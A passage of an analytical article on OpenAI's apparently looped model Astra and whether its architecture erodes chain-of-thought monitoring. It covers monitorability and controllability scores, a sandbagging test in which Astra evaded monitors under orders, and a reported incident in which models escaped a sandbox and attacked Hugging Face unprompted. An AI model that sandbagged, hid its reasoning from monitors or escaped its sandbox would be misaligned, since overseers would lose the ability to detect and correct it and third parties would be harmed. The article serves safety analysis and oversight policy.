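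Outsiders have guessed that Astra runs three or four loops, and Astral Codex Ten suggests two to four. Pachocki's limit can't settle the number because it fits many designs. OpenAI never published GPT-4's layer count. If it was 120, the figure that Astral Codex Ten uses for illustration, Astra could have up to 240 virtual layers, and each of these invented designs would reach that limit:

| Layers that run once | Shared block | Iterations | Virtual layers |
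|---|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | 2 | 240 |
| none | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 240 |

Two more iterations would double the depth of the design with the 120-layer block but add only 20 layers to the one with the 10-layer block. The 10-layer design would also give an overseer twenty loop ends to read instead of two.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested Astra with a suite that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Once Astra has finished a task, OpenAI asks another model, called the monitor, about Astra's behaviour, for example whether a hint influenced the response. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with a known label. The score, g-mean², is in its basic form the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of positives and clears 90% of negatives scores 0.72,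 while one that flags everything scores 0.

| What the monitor reads besides the task | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arises because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, that leave out evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others. In those two, OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra wrote what looked like an independent justification for them.

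Astra's higher score for actions is only partly good news. Its final answers mentioned the influence of hints more often in two settings, but in another it scored higher because it was worse than Sol at concealing a leak of confidential figures.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also be able to keep incriminating content out of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own version of this test and also measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The table also includes a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation.

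| Measurement | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750–1,250 tokens that obey the instruction (OpenAI) | 60.9% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Samples that obey the instruction (AISI) | 93% | 48% | not given |
| Time horizon in mathematics without a chain of thought (AISI) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | not given |
| Sandbagged answers caught from the chain of thought, when the model has orders to evade detection (OpenAI) | below 11% | nearly 100% | not given |

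OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style, so the comparison still isn't perfectly fair. A 1,000-token chain from Astra may cover more work than one of the same length from an older model.

In the sandbagging test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The company concludes from results like the one in the last row that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. But when OpenAI gave Astra hidden mathematics tasks that needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output, a monitor that could read everything always detected them.

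OpenAI infers that the risk may lie mostly in tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that even when a task requires written reasoning, the model can leave out the incriminating parts. Bürger and colleagues' findings on medical questions support this objection, because models needed the written reasoning to reach the answer but almost never mentioned the attribute that had influenced it.

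OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. But as the LessWrong post points out, some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought. This evidence becomes weaker as the chain of thought becomes less complete.

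### Does looping explain the decline?

Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought looks most like an effect of looping. The horizon is 30.9 minutes, almost nine times Sol's, which means that without writing out any steps, Astra solves about half of the problems that take people that long. Looping should lengthen the horizon and shorten the chains of thought, but a larger or better-trained model without loops should show the same changes.

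*Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress alone would have brought Astra to 5 to 9 minutes, which leaves a factor of about three to six unexplained. The estimate is an informal reading of a trend. AISI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

A modest increase in depth might fill the gap. One rough estimate from ordinary open models is that 1.3 times as many layers double this horizon, so doubling the layers would make it about six times as long. The estimate has several confounders, and repeated layers probably add less than new ones, but it suggests that doubling the depth may be enough to matter.

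Pachocki also compares Astra with GPT-4, while OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability relative to Sol. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within his limit, and Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Astra and Sol could equally have the same depth.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are not "differentially due to any architectural changes". This denial is narrower than many summaries of it, because it doesn't cover Astra's ability to work without a chain of thought. Korbak went further on X, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruling out both architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He was describing OpenAI's belief, and the company hasn't published the comparison behind it.

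In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three causes for the decline. First, reasoning is now mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise the tool use and messages, so training pressure can affect the reasoning too. Second, models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

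The last of these doesn't exclude looping, because looping is one way to get better results from pretraining. If Astra's loops made it better at predicting text, and that let it solve more problems silently, then Pachocki's explanation and his critics' could both be right.

The course of training gives slightly better evidence. OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. The architecture presumably stayed the same throughout, so it can't have caused this rise by itself. But OpenAI didn't see the same rise in earlier models, which also went through reinforcement learning. Astra or its training must therefore differ from those models in some other way, which could be the architecture, the training tasks, the data or the model's general ability.

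OpenAI may since have revised its view. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra links the loss of transparency to architectural decisions and training methods, as well as to growing capabilities and efforts to save computation. That would be hard to reconcile with the September statements, but Инк's summary is second-hand and doesn't mention looping, and "architectural decisions" could refer to many things. Инк also reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors, so Astra's score of 60.9% is only an indirect sign of risk.

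No published comparison isolates the effect of looping in a frontier model. The closest evidence comes from small models, where Wang and colleagues found that looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones. Astra's results show that a frontier model can become much harder to monitor through its text. They are only weak evidence that looping was the cause, because greater capability is predicted to have the same effects.

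### A dispute about the next model

Before OpenAI published its measurements, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to the article in The Information by writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Even then, he thought that Astra's recurrence was probably limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning. He mainly feared that developers would scale up the recurrence until models did almost all their reasoning without writing it down.

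Greenblatt also had a practical reason for concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He took part in the independent inquiry, which relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. He argues that reasoning in hidden states would have greatly undermined the investigation.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, took a similar position. According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, he said he didn't know whether Astra was significantly harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and completely destroy chain-of-thought monitoring.

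Others, including Astral Codex Ten, argue that only total depth matters. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind holds a similar view. He isn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he thinks a slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, first called the report "very bad if true", but after Pachocki's reply he decided that the increase in depth was minor.

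The two sides therefore disagree less than their first reactions suggest. Shlegeris and Pachocki both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that listed recurrent architectures as a threat to monitoring. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's depth is not far outside the range of ordinary models. It is unclear whether OpenAI or its competitors will stay near that depth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to set up an industry-wide standard.

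Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who declined to comment on the architecture, rejects the premise that developers should preserve readable chains of thought as a matter of principle. He considers them too fragile to be a long-term basis for safety. Nanda replies that they are the best tool available now and that losing them would be a major tragedy. Achiam's argument is a good reason to develop other methods, but it isn't evidence that those methods are ready to replace readable chains of thought.

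Pachocki writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the system card, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. OpenAI doesn't name the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a future model has crossed it. A limit on monitorability scores would work better than a limit on loops alone, since scores can fall for reasons other than added loops.

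Outsiders have so far depended on what OpenAI's staff choose to post, and that source has become less certain. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had raised concerns about monitorability. Korbak had been investigating why Astra's controllability rose. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and said their dismissal had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account.

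### Disclosures that would let outsiders judge

OpenAI could settle much of the argument about depth by publishing the size of the shared block, the range of iteration counts in training, and the counts it uses in its products. If it wants to keep the layer counts secret, it could give Astra's depth as a multiple of Sol's. It should also state whether choosing a higher reasoning effort changes the iteration count, and how far the count can rise before performance stops improving. Outsiders would also need to know whether the loops share a cache, because a shared cache could extend hidden calculations across tokens.

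OpenAI could test whether looping lowers monitorability by running Astra's weights at several iteration counts on the same tasks. For each count, it could publish the monitorability scores, the length of the chains of thought and the time horizon without a chain of thought. If that horizon fell from 31 minutes to 10 with fewer iterations while performance with a chain of thought hardly changed, that would be strong evidence that the loops support silent reasoning. If both got worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be failing at an iteration count it hadn't trained for. Comparing two smaller models with the same data and training, one looped and one not, would help to tell these cases apart.

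It is also unclear how readable Astra's hidden state is at the end of each loop. That depends largely on whether training scored the output of every loop, as in Ouro, or only the last. OpenAI could report how often each loop's top token matches the final one, both on ordinary text and in runs where the model misbehaves. Measuring agreement only on ordinary text would reveal little about the tokens that matter most to an overseer.

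OpenAI already uses hidden states in its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that starts with probes on the model's internal activity. Other models then review the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full transcript. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

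This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the system, and the result doesn't show how much the probes contributed compared with the reviewers who read text. If Astra is looped, outsiders would also need to know which iterations the probes read and whether OpenAI retests the probes when the iteration count changes. In one of the small Ouro models, a direction fitted after four loops worked much worse after one.

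External evaluators have had limited access even to Astra's text. OpenAI reports that AISI couldn't complete its monitorability tests on tasks where the model acts over many steps. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries that users see in place of the raw reasoning were missing. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days with the model and could see its chain of thought on two of them. To test the effects of looping, evaluators would need recordings of the hidden states at every iteration, runs with known labels, and permission to change the iteration count. OpenAI could provide this on its own computers without releasing the weights.

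Achiam objects that public disclosure of technical methods helps other developers catch up, and some details could do that. The policy commentator Dean W. Ball proposes laws to establish audits by independent experts, who could examine a lab's architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. He compares this to the auditing of listed companies' accounts. An auditor could verify the maximum depth at which Astra can run, including at settings customers can't choose, and publish that figure without revealing how OpenAI built the model.
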